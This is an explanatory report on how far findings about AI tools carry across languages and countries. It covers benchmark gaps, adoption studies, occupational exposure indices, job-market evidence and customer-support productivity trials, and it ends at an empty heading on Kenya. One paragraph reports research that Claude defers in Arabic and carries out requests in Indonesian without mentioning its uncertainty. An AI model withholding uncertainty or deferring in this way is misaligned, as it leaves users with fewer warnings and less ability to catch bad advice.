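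A model's overall score does not show how much worse it performs in lower-resource languages. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B both averaged about 65 percent over all nine languages, but Qwen lost 26.8 points in the lower-resource languages and Gemma only 9.7. Medical training did not help either, since the three specialised models lost 14 to 21 points. A hospital in Durban that chose a medical model because of its English results could easily end up with a worse tool than a general one.

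The gap is wider on tasks with many steps. Caciolai and colleagues gave seven agents the same tasks in English and in ten other widely spoken languages, such as German, Hindi and Japanese. Every agent did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points. The researchers counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7 percent of tasks in English and 73.6 percent in the other languages. With only one attempt, which is what most users make, its gap was 14 points instead of 9.

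For Claude Opus 4.7, Caciolai and colleagues attributed 55 percent of the gap to real failures by the agent, 35 percent to translation defects and the rest to the automatic marking. The agent's failures alone are still a substantial loss in languages where the exam benchmarks show almost none. In one family of open models, larger models scored higher in every language, but scores rose faster in English, so the gap grew from 8 points to 13.

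Findings about chatbots that answer factual questions now transfer fairly safely between major languages, if people in the target population get one of the best models. Findings about agents that book travel or process invoices do not yet transfer safely, even from English to German.

### How a weaker tool can reverse an effect

Suppose a worker sorts insurance claims and gets 70 percent right on her own. She then gets an AI tool and always follows its advice, so her accuracy becomes the tool's. If the tool is right 90 percent of the time in English, she gains 20 percentage points. If it is right 60 percent of the time in her own language, she loses 10. A product with the same name would then help her in English and hurt her in her own language, even though she is doing the same task.

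Whether the tool helps or harms depends on the user's own accuracy. A trainee who gets only half the claims right would gain 10 points from a tool that is right 60 percent of the time. A poor tool can therefore help in the places with the fewest trained people and do harm where staff already know the work, so an effect found in a richer country may not always shrink in a poorer one.

The scores in the table can replace the invented numbers. Suppose each Claude model were right 90 percent of the time on her claims in English and lost as much accuracy in Yoruba as it does on exam questions. Haiku 4.5 would then be right about 47 percent of the time in Yoruba, and she would lose 23 points by using it. Haiku 5.5 would be right 78 percent of the time, and she would gain 8 points. With Fable 5.2 she would gain 19.

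Few people follow every piece of advice, and checking changes the result more when the tool is weak. Suppose a user judges 70 of every 100 claims correctly on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. If she always follows a tool that is right 60 percent of the time, it corrects her on 18 claims and misleads her on 28, a net loss of 10. If she spots half of the bad advice, it misleads her on only 14, a net gain of 4. Spotting half of the bad advice improves her result by 14 points with this tool, but by only 3.5 points with one that is right 90 percent of the time.

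Whether a user can spot bad advice depends partly on how the tool presents it, and that also varies by language. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a newsletter post on research Anthropic published in July, reports that Claude tends to challenge the user's assumptions in English and Russian, to defer in Arabic, and to carry out requests in Indonesian without mentioning its own uncertainty. If that is right, a clerk using Claude in Indonesian gets fewer warnings than one using it in English, even when the answers are equally accurate.

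### Whether poor language support holds back use

Answer quality may also affect the second link in the chain, whether people use the tool at all. Misra and colleagues at Microsoft tried to measure this across 147 countries and territories. They sorted languages into high, middle and low resource by the amount of text in a large web collection, then gave each country the category of its dominant language. Their outcome was Microsoft's estimate of the share of working-age people who use AI.

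In countries where a low-resource language dominates, 9.9 percent of people used AI, compared with 21.3 percent elsewhere. But the first group is also poorer and less connected, so the researchers ran a regression that controlled for GDP per capita, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, and gave more weight to the comparison countries most like the first group. The regression predicted that adoption in the first group would have been 12.1 percent if more text had been available in their languages. Actual adoption was 10.0 percent.

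Misra and colleagues call the 2.1-point gap a shortfall of about 20 percent because they divide it by the actual figure of 10.0. Adoption was 17 percent lower than predicted. The uncertainty range is wide, from 4 to 38 percent on their measure. Two of their four methods gave intervals that just include zero, and after weighting, the comparison group was equivalent to only about 21 countries. Even if the estimate were exactly right, language would explain less than a fifth of the raw difference.

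The country labels are also rough. Benin and Côte d'Ivoire both have French as their official language, yet Benin is labelled high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire low-resource. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is labelled high-resource, although many Congolese prefer Lingala or Swahili to French. Errors like these usually make a real difference look smaller, so the true effect may be larger, and the researchers found similar or larger effects when they labelled countries in other ways. But the regression leaves out literacy and schooling. If countries with low-resource languages also have more adults who cannot read, part of the apparent language effect is due to literacy, and better Chichewa text would not remove it. The study is decent evidence that language matters for adoption, but weak evidence of the size of the effect.

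Japan offers a different kind of evidence because AI tools got better at Japanese while most other things stayed the same. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the share of people using AI in Japan rose by 3.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, and credits better Japanese as one cause. Accuracy on the Japanese version of MMLU rose from 50 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 to 80 percent with GPT-4o in 2024, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. On the harder MMLU-Pro, GPT-5 scored 87 percent in Japanese and 85 percent in English. South Korea had a similar surge in AI use after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean.

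The timing fits Microsoft's explanation, but the other evidence is mixed. Microsoft describes Japan's rise as more than three times the global average, but by its own global figure of 1.5 points, the rise was a little over twice the average. Britain gained 3.3 points in the same quarter and Ireland 3.8, and neither had a language barrier to remove. Relative growth supports Microsoft's explanation better, since Japan's share of users rose by 34 percent from the first half of 2025, against about 18 percent for the world. But Microsoft also mentions new national policies and a wider choice of AI products in Japan. A sharper test would compare Japanese people who already worked comfortably in English with those who did not. If language was the obstacle, the second group should account for most of the growth.

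Laos doesn't fit neatly with the theory that low-resource languages hold down AI adoption. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* names Laos and Malawi as countries where this happens, yet the share of people using AI in Laos grew by 31 percent between mid-2025 and early 2026, nearly as fast as in Japan. Many Laotians understand Thai, which models handle much better than Lao, and classifying the country by its national language doesn't account for that.

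### How the tool reaches people

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) presents a major opportunity for poorer countries in what it calls small AI, meaning cheap tools that people reach by text message, voice call or basic phone. These channels make access far easier, but they also change the tool. A single text message holds 160 Latin characters, or 70 in most other scripts, so a full-page answer that helped a nurse in a laptop trial would arrive as two sentences or as a long string of separate messages. The effect found in the trial is unlikely to carry over to text messages unchanged.

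A voice interface lets people who cannot read use the tool, but it adds a step that can fail. If the speech recogniser garbles one question in five and the model answers 90 percent of the rest correctly, only 72 percent of callers get a right answer. The claims worker who gets 70 percent right alone would then gain almost nothing from an otherwise excellent tool. Speech recognition is usually much worse for rare languages, dialects and cheap microphones than for a newsreader's English, and text benchmarks don't measure this difference.

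Sometimes a tool helps mainly because of how it is delivered. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), Björkegren and colleagues studied 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who sent about 40,000 questions to a chatbot over 17 months, and ran the same questions through Google. Loading an average web result used about 3,100 times as much data as an AI answer. The data alone for a thousand web results cost $2.41, while a thousand AI answers cost $0.30 in total. Other teachers, who did not know which answers came from the AI, rated its answers as more relevant, more helpful and more often correct. Only 2 percent of the web results contained material from Sierra Leone.

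The study compared the tool with web search over an expensive connection, in a country that few websites cover. A school in Leeds has cheap broadband and thousands of pages written for the English curriculum, so the tool would lose much of its advantage there. The advantage might well hold in a remote part of a rich country where people pay a lot for satellite data. The study also measured only the quality of the answers, so it does not show whether pupils learned more.

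The cost advantage also wouldn't transfer automatically to another poor country, because AI costs more in some languages. Companies charge developers by the token, which is a piece of a word or sometimes a single character. A model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits unfamiliar languages into more and shorter pieces than familiar ones. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compared how many tokens the same content takes in different languages. With OpenAI's o200k tokenizer, French needs 1.2 times as many tokens as English, Hausa 1.4, Swahili 1.5, Zulu 2.3 and Amharic 7.4.

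At 7.4 times the tokens, the answers that cost 30 cents per thousand in Sierra Leone would cost about $2.20 per thousand in Amharic, almost as much as the data for the web results. The cost depends heavily on which model the developer picks. Google's Gemma 4 needs only 2.5 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, and Meta cut its ratio from 9.7 in Llama 3.1 to 3.1 in Llama 4. Extra tokens also slow down answers and reduce how much text the model can consider at once, so a long patient record that fits in English may not fit in Amharic. Agents can also cost more because they use their tools more often. Caciolai and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 used its tools 22 percent more often outside English, and 41 percent more often in Hindi, without getting better results.

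Free products make the problem worse because they commonly run on a weaker model or switch to one after a set amount of use. Using Haiku 5.5 instead of Fable 5.2 lowers scores relative to English by 1.7 points in Spanish and 11.5 in Yoruba, on top of whatever the smaller model loses in English itself. The people least able to pay for the better model are often the ones who would gain most from it. A trial that gave every participant a paid account is a much better guide to what the free version might do for Spanish speakers in Madrid than for Yoruba speakers in Ibadan.

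### When the tested version is out of date

A randomized trial can take two years to plan, run and publish, and by then few people still use the model it tested. Anthropic already marks Opus 4.1, a strong model in the summer of 2025, as deprecated. Even if models have improved since an older trial, its result is not necessarily the minimum effect to expect from current ones.

That reasoning works when the quality of the answers limited the effect and people without the tool are no better off than before. If the claims worker gained 10 points from a model that was right 80 percent of the time, she should gain about 25 from one that is right 95 percent of the time. The reasoning also applies to some disappointing results. A trial in Swahili that failed because the 2023 model wrote bad Swahili is now weak evidence against the idea.

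As models improve, an English-language trial can become a better guide to other languages than it was when it was run. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in many of the early experiments, scored 70 percent on MMLU in English. Fable 5.2 scores higher than that in Yoruba if its English score is above 71 percent, and GPT-4o had already reached 89 percent in English in 2024. At least on exam questions, a Yoruba speaker with the best current model has a stronger tool than the English speakers in those experiments had. If the weaker tool helped them, answer quality is no longer a good reason to doubt that a current model would help Yoruba speakers.

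A better tool can still give a smaller advantage if the comparison group also has better help. Suppose the worker's colleagues without the official tool now ask a free chatbot that is right 92 percent of the time. The 95 percent tool then gives her a 3-point advantage over them, compared with 10 points in the original trial, although it is far better than the tool tested there.

A better model doesn't help where something else was already the obstacle, such as a clinic having no drugs to prescribe. It can also change how people behave. If a tool's error rate halves, but a worker who used to catch half its errors now trusts it enough to stop checking, just as many bad answers get past her. In education, a more capable chatbot may do more of the pupil's work, so exam results may not improve.

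Some new versions of an AI tool amount to different treatments. A 2023 assistant suggested a reply that an employee could edit, while a 2026 agent may send the reply itself. Evidence about the assistant covers suggestions combined with an employee's judgement. We can learn very little from it about what happens when the employee sees the message only after the customer does, however accurate the agent is.

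A ministry can get the exact version used in a trial only if the developer released the model for download, because companies retire the models they host. In *HealMed*, the downloadable models were also the ones whose performance dropped most in Swahili and Zulu. For a country that works in one of those languages, keeping the tested tool may mean keeping one that performs poorly, and it is often safer to use the newer model and repeat the check of its answers.

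## Checking whether people elsewhere do the same work

An AI tool that works equally well in two countries will still change their economies by different amounts if people there do different work. A chatbot that drafts contracts is more useful to a country with many lawyers than to one where most people farm rice. Economists usually measure this difference with an exposure index, and most of these indices are based on descriptions of American jobs.

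### How an exposure index is made

The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Take a list of tasks for each occupation. Most researchers use O*NET, the US government's database of job descriptions.
2. Score each task for how much AI could help with it.
3. Average the task scores to get a score for the occupation.
4. Average the occupation scores over the whole workforce, so that an occupation with more workers counts for more.

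Step 2 needs the most judgement. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how Eloundou and colleagues did it in the study that made the method popular. People and GPT-4 judged whether AI could halve the time a task took without lowering its quality. An occupation scores 0.4 if 8 of its 20 tasks pass. By this method, about 80 percent of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent at least half.

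These figures don't forecast job losses. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* explains that exposure can mean that AI takes over some tasks, speeds the worker up, or changes the mix of tasks in the job. The scores also go out of date, because Eloundou and colleagues had to base them on a fixed list of what models could do at the time.

Step 4 is simple arithmetic:

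country's exposure = sum of (workers in each occupation × its score) ÷ all workers

Murugan and colleagues calculated an index for 141 countries, using occupation scores from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. Luxembourg scored highest at 0.37 and Burundi lowest at 0.14. The share of white-collar workers alone explains 91 percent of the variation between countries, so the index is close to a count of office workers. Nearly 70 percent of Burundi's score comes from subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers, who have very low scores but are numerous. All other workers contribute only about 0.04.

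Murugan and colleagues validate their index by showing that it predicts AI use. A country that scores 0.10 higher has about 12 times as much Claude use per person, and the share of people who use any generative AI, as estimated by Microsoft, is 19 percentage points higher. But income explains 77 percent of the variation in exposure. Richer countries use more AI for many reasons, including better internet, so almost any measure that tracks wealth would also predict AI use.

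### Same job title, different tasks

Researchers do the first three steps once and apply the result everywhere, so an accounts clerk in Lilongwe gets the same score as one in Ohio. Murugan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they neglect such differences between countries.

In this invented example, the four tasks have the same scores in both places, and only the time clerks spend on them differs.

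| Task | Score | Share of US clerk's time | Share of local clerk's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering and checking records on a computer | 0.8 | 40% | 10% |
| Writing letters and emails | 0.7 | 30% | 15% |
| Dealing with visitors and callers | 0.3 | 20% | 20% |
| Stamping, filing and carrying paper | 0.1 | 10% | 55% |
| Occupation's score | | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The clerk's score halves, although her title is the same and the AI is just as good. The effect on the national result depends on how researchers report it. Suppose 60 percent of workers are farmers who score 0.1, 30 percent are traders who score 0.25, and 10 percent are clerks, whose score falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when researchers use local tasks. The national average falls modestly, from 0.195 to 0.165. But if researchers count the share of jobs that score above 0.5, the figure falls from 10 percent to zero.

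Broad job categories make the problem worse. Murugan and colleagues had employment data for only 40 groups of occupations, while the international classification has 436 occupations. A woman with a market stall and an assistant in a department store are both grouped as sales workers, though only the assistant is likely to have stock software and many customer emails. Labour force surveys generally include informal workers, those without registered employers or contracts, so the index counts them but gives them the same scores as their formal counterparts.

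AI also affects informal workers differently. In *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help some very small businesses reach customers. But they think informal workers face a greater risk of automation and have less social protection if they lose their income, and that these risks may outweigh the gains in the short run.

### Jobs without a computer or a connection

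An exposure index also counts workers who lack the equipment to use AI. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a study by ILO and World Bank economists, used household surveys to check how many exposed workers are online. About 12 percent of jobs in Mali are exposed to generative AI, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs have internet access, which leaves 1.2 percent of Malian workers both exposed and connected. In Switzerland about a third of workers are exposed, and all of them are online. Shop assistants make up a similar share of employment in Poland (6.7 percent) and Guinea-Bissau (5.1 percent), but nearly all of those in Poland have internet access, compared with only 4.3 percent in Guinea-Bissau.

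Many workplaces also have unreliable electricity. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack a reliable supply, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026).

The lack of equipment doesn't affect all jobs equally. Gmyrek and colleagues found that in poorer countries the people in jobs open to automation, such as clerks, are mostly online already, while many of the people AI could help are not. They conclude that poorer countries may feel the disruption sooner than the benefit. The disruption may come later than they suggest, because a firm replaces a clerk when software is cheaper than her wages, and her own internet access has little to do with that. Murugan and colleagues put the average white-collar wage at $7,778 a month in the United States and $1,740 in India,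 after adjusting for India's lower prices. The gap is wider at market exchange rates, and many AI products cost about the same in dollars everywhere, so an Indian firm saves less by automating the same job.

### Attempts to correct the index

The ILO's 2025 index, built with Poland's National Research Institute, uses a Polish list of nearly 30,000 tasks instead of the American one. In a survey, 1,640 workers judged how far AI could automate tasks from a sample of 2,861. Experts reviewed their answers, and a model predicted scores for the remaining tasks. This avoids relying on American job descriptions, but Poland is a fairly rich European country, and a Polish clerk's work is probably more like an American clerk's than a Malawian clerk's.

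The ILO index also uses the spread of task scores within an occupation. If every task in a job scores 0.5, AI could do a bit of everything. If half the tasks score 0.9 and half 0.1, AI could take over half of the job and leave the worker to do the rest, perhaps faster and better. The ILO sorts exposed occupations into four "gradients" by their average score and spread. Jobs in gradients 1 and 2 lean towards augmentation, where AI helps the worker, and those in gradients 3 and 4 lean towards automation.

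Gmyrek and colleagues then tried to correct the index for local tasks, using two surveys that asked workers in 46 countries what they do in their jobs. The OECD survey mainly covers richer countries, and the World Bank survey covers towns and cities in poorer ones. In the same kinds of occupation, workers in poorer countries did less analytical work, did more manual work and used computers less. After the correction, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped well down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that the usual indices overstate exposure in poorer countries, and note that Lewandowski and colleagues concluded the same using a different method.

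The correction is probably in the right direction, but its size is doubtful. The World Bank's surveys date from 2012 to 2016, while some of the OECD data are from 2023, so part of the gap comes from computers spreading through offices in the years between. Many people in poorer countries also skipped the questions about tasks, so Gmyrek and colleagues predicted their tasks from their answers about using a computer at work, assuming that the link between computers and tasks is the same everywhere. The correction for poorer countries is therefore, in effect, an adjustment for computer use.

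Even with the same index, the result depends on the employment data. In the ILO's global model, 11 percent of jobs in low-income countries are exposed, while Gmyrek and colleagues get about 15 percent with the same scores and a different set of countries. For the many countries that lack detailed job data, Gmyrek and colleagues used exposure values from a similar country. Their sample of 135 countries doesn't include China, so it covers only about 31 percent of employment in upper-middle-income countries.

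Some findings about exposure transfer much better than national averages do. In low-income countries, 32.5 percent of college graduates have exposed jobs, compared with 37.7 percent in high-income countries, a far smaller gap than for the whole workforce. A study of American graduates may therefore help us understand graduates in Dakar, provided their tasks are similar too. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries where Murugan and colleagues could compare them, because more women work in offices and sales. The pattern reverses in India and Pakistan because more women there work in farming and household businesses.

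### The World Bank's estimates of jobs

The World Bank used exposure to estimate how AI might affect jobs across the developing world in its *World Development Report 2026*.

| Share of jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI could meaningfully raise productivity | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| At risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |

Jobs in rich countries are more than three times as likely to be at risk as jobs in poorer countries, but only slightly more likely to be ones that AI could improve. For each job at risk, poorer countries have about 3.6 that AI could improve, and rich countries have about 1.3. Much of the report's optimism is based on this difference.

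The announcement of these figures doesn't include the World Bank's method, but the Bank lists the study by Gmyrek and colleagues among the report's background papers, and the numbers fit that study's method closely. In the study, about 17 percent of jobs worldwide fall in the gradients that lean towards augmentation and about 8 percent in those that lean towards automation. If the Bank did use this method, the 16.2 percent is a share of job titles and would not account for workers without internet or clerks who spend the day stamping paper.

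How much the figure would shrink depends on what counts as having the technology. Gmyrek and colleagues found that 15 percent of the jobs that AI could augment, 67 million out of 442 million, belong to people without internet access. The World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean* found that digital gaps hold back up to half of such jobs in that region, about 17 million. The share is higher there, even though Latin America is better connected than most of the developing world, because the Latin American study measured whether people use digital technology at work, while the newer one measured whether they have internet access at all, often at home. A shop assistant in Lima, for example, may use apps on a phone but work in a shop that keeps its records on paper.

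The Latin American study also estimated that AI could improve 8 to 14 percent of jobs, below the 16.2 percent for all developing countries. It used an older version of the ILO index, which left many occupations in an uncertain category. A reader comparing the two numbers might conclude that Latin America stands to gain less than Africa and Asia, when the difference came from the change in the index.

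### What has happened to jobs so far

Exposure is a prediction of how AI will affect jobs, and studies of actual jobs have so far found different effects. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll data and found, as Gmyrek and colleagues report, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, even after controlling for changes at each firm. Wages hardly changed. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to Danish administrative records and found little change in workers' earnings or hours.

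The American and Danish studies measured different things, so their results don't show that AI destroys jobs in America but not in Denmark, or that Danish labour laws explain the difference. The American study compares young people across occupations, so it would pick up firms that stop hiring beginners. The Danish study compares workers who use chatbots with similar workers who don't, so it would miss people whom firms never hired.

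Both findings could be true of the same country. In a workforce of a million, there might be 20,000 people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. A 13 percent fall in their employment would eliminate 2,600 jobs, or about a quarter of one percent of all employment, while the people still in work carried on much as before. To find out whether the two countries differ, someone would have to run the American comparison on Danish records, or the Danish one on American workers.

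*Who Takes the Hit?* avoids this problem by using one method for 84 countries. AMRO (2026), an economic research office for East and South-East Asia, presented the study at a seminar. It covers 555 million job advertisements from early 2021 to mid-2025, and compares the half of occupations that AI could more easily replace with the other half, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In high-income countries, advertisements for the more replaceable half fell by 5.8 percent relative to the others, and the gap grew over time. In middle- and low-income countries, the effect was much smaller and statistically insignificant.

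| Evidence | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US payrolls | Workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed occupations and in less exposed ones | About 13% fall in relative employment |
| Danish records | Workers who use chatbots and those who don't | Little change in earnings or hours |
| Job advertisements, high-income countries | More and less replaceable occupations | 5.8% relative fall |
| Job advertisements, other countries | More and less replaceable occupations | Much smaller, insignificant |

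Even with a shared method, the data may not be comparable. In poor countries, most hiring happens by word of mouth, and online job advertisements come largely from formal, urban employers. But these employers are the most likely to use AI, so any distortion from relying on advertisements should make the effect easier to see there. The difference between rich and poorer countries is therefore probably real.

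Among countries with similar incomes, job advertisements fell more where generative AI use, years of schooling, English proficiency and exports of digital services were higher. This pattern suggests that poorer countries are seeing less displacement because they use less AI, and that displacement may grow as adoption rises. It also implies that the average for middle-income countries is a poor guide to the Philippines, where English is widespread and call centres are a major employer.

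### Work done for customers abroad

Every national index is less reliable for call-centre workers and freelancers, because their jobs depend on what customers in other countries do. A bank in Chicago can replace its support staff in Manila with AI even if nobody in Manila uses it. Gambacorta and colleagues cite early evidence of negative effects on call centres and outsourcing firms in India and the Philippines. Gmyrek and colleagues describe a study by Betai and Chen of a large online marketplace where clients in rich countries hire people in poorer ones. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of outsourced service positions there fell by an average of 39 percent and the value of the contracts by 48 percent. Relatively few workers moved to more complex, better-paid tasks.

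These figures come from one marketplace and mostly cover work delivered online, so they can't represent a whole labour market. They are still compatible with the weak effect in local job advertisements, since a Chicago firm looking for a freelance translator does not advertise in a Kenyan newspaper.

Money sent home by migrants can also raise a country's exposure to AI. Murugan and colleagues calculate that remittances from Russia equal 37 percent of Tajikistan's GDP. Tajikistan's own exposure is below average, but it rises above average once they count the exposure of the Russian economy that pays these wages. This assumes that Tajik migrants' wages are as exposed as the Russian economy as a whole. If the migrants mostly do manual jobs, which AI can't do, the adjustment overstates their risk.

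### Forecasts for poorer economies

The World Bank argues that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. It notes that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. That is fast, but half is less than those countries' share of the world's population, which is about three-quarters. Website visits also don't measure use at work. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that 23 percent of formal Indian firms use some form of AI, compared with 43 percent of American firms, and that the gap is wider for advanced uses.

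The UN Development Programme (UNDP) expects the opposite. *What will AI do to global inequality*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes its warning of "a new era of rising inequality between countries" after fifty years in which poorer countries had been catching up.

The World Bank and the UNDP disagree less about the technology than about whether poorer countries will be ready for it. Gambacorta and colleagues simulate a decade in which AI adds 0.5 percent a year to productivity in the United States, with the effect elsewhere depending on each country's industries and its readiness for AI. If the gaps in readiness stay as they are, GDP rises by over 2 percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging ones. If other countries close half of their gap with the United States, the difference is less than 1 point. So in this model more than half of the divergence comes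 from a gap that governments could narrow. The World Bank assumes in its forecast that they will, and the UNDP's warning fits the case in which they don't.

Besides readiness, forecasters disagree about whether AI supplies the expertise that poorer countries lack or needs experts to work with. The World Bank expects AI tools to give farmers, nurses and teachers advice they couldn't get before. The economist Björkegren, who has since taken up the question with two colleagues in *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (November 2026), argued for caution in an earlier essay, *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*. Firms in rich countries are adding AI to the work of managers, technicians and professionals, who make up 41 percent of workers there but under 10 percent in low- and middle-income countries. If all workers produced the same amount and AI made this group 20 percent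 more productive, output would grow by about 8 percent in a rich country and at most 2 percent in a poorer one.

The shortage of professionals matters less as AI agents need less guidance, and it would stop mattering if AI could do the work unsupervised. A small manufacturer with no marketing department could then ask for a whole advertising campaign, and Björkegren thinks full automation could help less educated workers more than assistants for professionals would. He still doubts that it would transform smallholder farming, because the main constraints there are different.

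In models where AI replaces workers on a large scale, the results depend on who owns the AI. The forum essay uses a standard trade theory in which rich countries have plenty of skilled workers and poor countries plenty of unskilled ones. If AI does skilled work cheaply, skilled wages fall everywhere, and the wage gap between rich and poor countries narrows. But the profits from AI go to its owners, and the essay assumes that rich countries own 80 percent of it. If those countries have a fifth of the world's people, their profit per person is 16 times that of poorer countries. To keep the overall gap from widening, poorer countries would have to receive about two-thirds of the profits, but they now own a low single-digit share of the capital.

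According to the essay, however, skills account for only about half of the income differences between countries, and competition between AI companies could pass the gains on to users instead of owners. The result also depends on which workers AI replaces. In an older model, from *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, robots substitute for labour in general, and advanced countries gain more because they were already more productive.

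Slow adoption can widen the gap even without any change in ownership. In a growth model published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, poorer countries adopt AI some years after rich ones. If a country is always ten years behind and the leader grows by 2 percent a year, the leader is 22 percent richer. If AI raises the leader's growth to 10 percent a year, the same delay eventually leaves the leader 2.6 times as rich as the other country. Proenca (2026), who designed the model, advises poorer countries in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* to help their firms acquire AI-driven machines. He assumes that such powerful AI will arrive but doesn't predict when. A finance ministry that expects AI to be a useful assistant for the next ten years has more reason to spend on electricity and training first.

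## Comparing productivity results across workplaces and small firms

An exposure index identifies the jobs that AI could change, and field experiments measure how much it changes them. The most cited result from these experiments is that AI helps the least skilled workers most. If that held everywhere, countries with few trained staff could expect larger gains than rich ones. But most of the evidence comes from people who answer customers or write short documents, and a trial with small businesses in Kenya found the reverse of the skill result.

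### Customer support in the Philippines and China

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), covers 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American company that sells business software. An AI tool read each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. The tool used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the tool's developer trained further on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. This study is separate from Brynjolfsson's payroll research with Chandar and Chen.

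The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Trainers could take only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team started in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's output after getting the tool with the change among agents without it. Managers chose who went first, so this comparison is weaker than a randomized trial. An earlier pilot gave the tool to about half of roughly 50 agents, chosen at random. Its results were similar, but the researchers had no data on its control group.

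On average, agents with the tool solved 15 percent more customer problems per hour, about 2.3 instead of 2.0. The bottom fifth of agents by skill improved by 36 percent, and the top fifth did not measurably improve. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year in the job did not improve. With the tool, agents two months into the job did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The best agents solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems than before, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

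In this study, 89 percent of the agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines, but the customers were American and the chats were in English. An outsourcing firm in Manila that serves Americans therefore closely resembles the setting studied. A Philippine bank that answers its customers in Tagalog and an Ohio support desk staffed by Americans resemble it much less. The tool improved Filipino agents' English more than American agents', so the Ohio desk would miss part of the benefit, though probably a small part, because most agents already scored above 4 out of 5 for fluency.

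A small firm would find the result harder to reproduce. The tool probably helped weaker agents by passing on the habits of stronger ones, which it had learned from the company's archive. A shop with six employees has no such archive, and an ordinary chatbot would be a different treatment from the one studied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against generalizing from one tool, one firm and one occupation.

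Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied similar work done in Chinese. Agents at Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba, handle returns, refunds and late deliveries. For four weeks in early 2024, Taobao gave an assistant to a random half of 5,940 agents who had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant used Alibaba's Qwen models to suggest what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

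Agents with access to the assistant identified the problem 8.2 percent faster, but their chats were only 1.1 percent shorter. Identifying the problem takes about 36 seconds of a chat that lasts nearly eight minutes, and agents often have to wait for sellers to approve a solution. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, about 38 percent, did not change. Alibaba had not changed its rules on what agents could offer, so the assistant could help agents refuse a request faster and more politely but could not get customers refunds that the rules didn't allow.

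On an average day, an agent with access to the assistant used its suggestions in 29 percent of chats, and 18 percent of agents never used them. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the suggestions in every chat would have an effect about four times as large as merely having access. A company applying the result should therefore first estimate how often its own staff would use such a tool.

The pattern by skill is similar to the one in the Philippines but more extreme. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the best agents' routines, since those agents spent longer in other customers' chats and kept people waiting.

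These estimates are probably too large. Even if the fourth quintile, which showed no clear change, counts as zero, the five estimates average about 0.16 points, nearly four times the rise for all agents. Regression to the mean could explain the gap. Agents with unusually bad ratings one month tend to improve the next, with or without AI, and agents with unusually good ratings tend to slip. Comparing each quintile with control agents from the same quintile would remove this effect, but comparing it with all control agents would not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for regression to the mean in their data and found no strong sign of it.

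### Education gaps on a single task

Both customer-support studies compare people a company had already hired for the same job. Hiring removes most of the differences in education, so even the weakest agent may be well educated by local standards. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of people. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, through survey companies. Each participant used a short report to work out what had gone wrong in a business, then answered an email from an imaginary boss with a proposed solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

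Without AI, participants who had completed less than half of a degree scored 0.55 standard deviations below the rest. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Someone in the middle of a group who improves by one overtakes about a third of the group.) With AI, both groups did better and the gap shrank by about three-quarters, to 0.14. Everyone then answered some questions about the task without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, so they had not simply handed the work to it. But they were still 0.20 standard deviations behind the more educated group.

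The experiment left out people without a secondary school diploma or a computer, and 35 percent of eligible participants did not finish. About 13 percent of the control group probably used AI anyway, which would make the measured gains smaller than the true gains. The researchers preloaded the report into the assistant, so participants did not have to explain the problem to it. In a real office, describing the situation may be the hardest part, and Cruces and colleagues found that more educated participants wrote more detailed instructions.

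### Advice for business owners in Kenya

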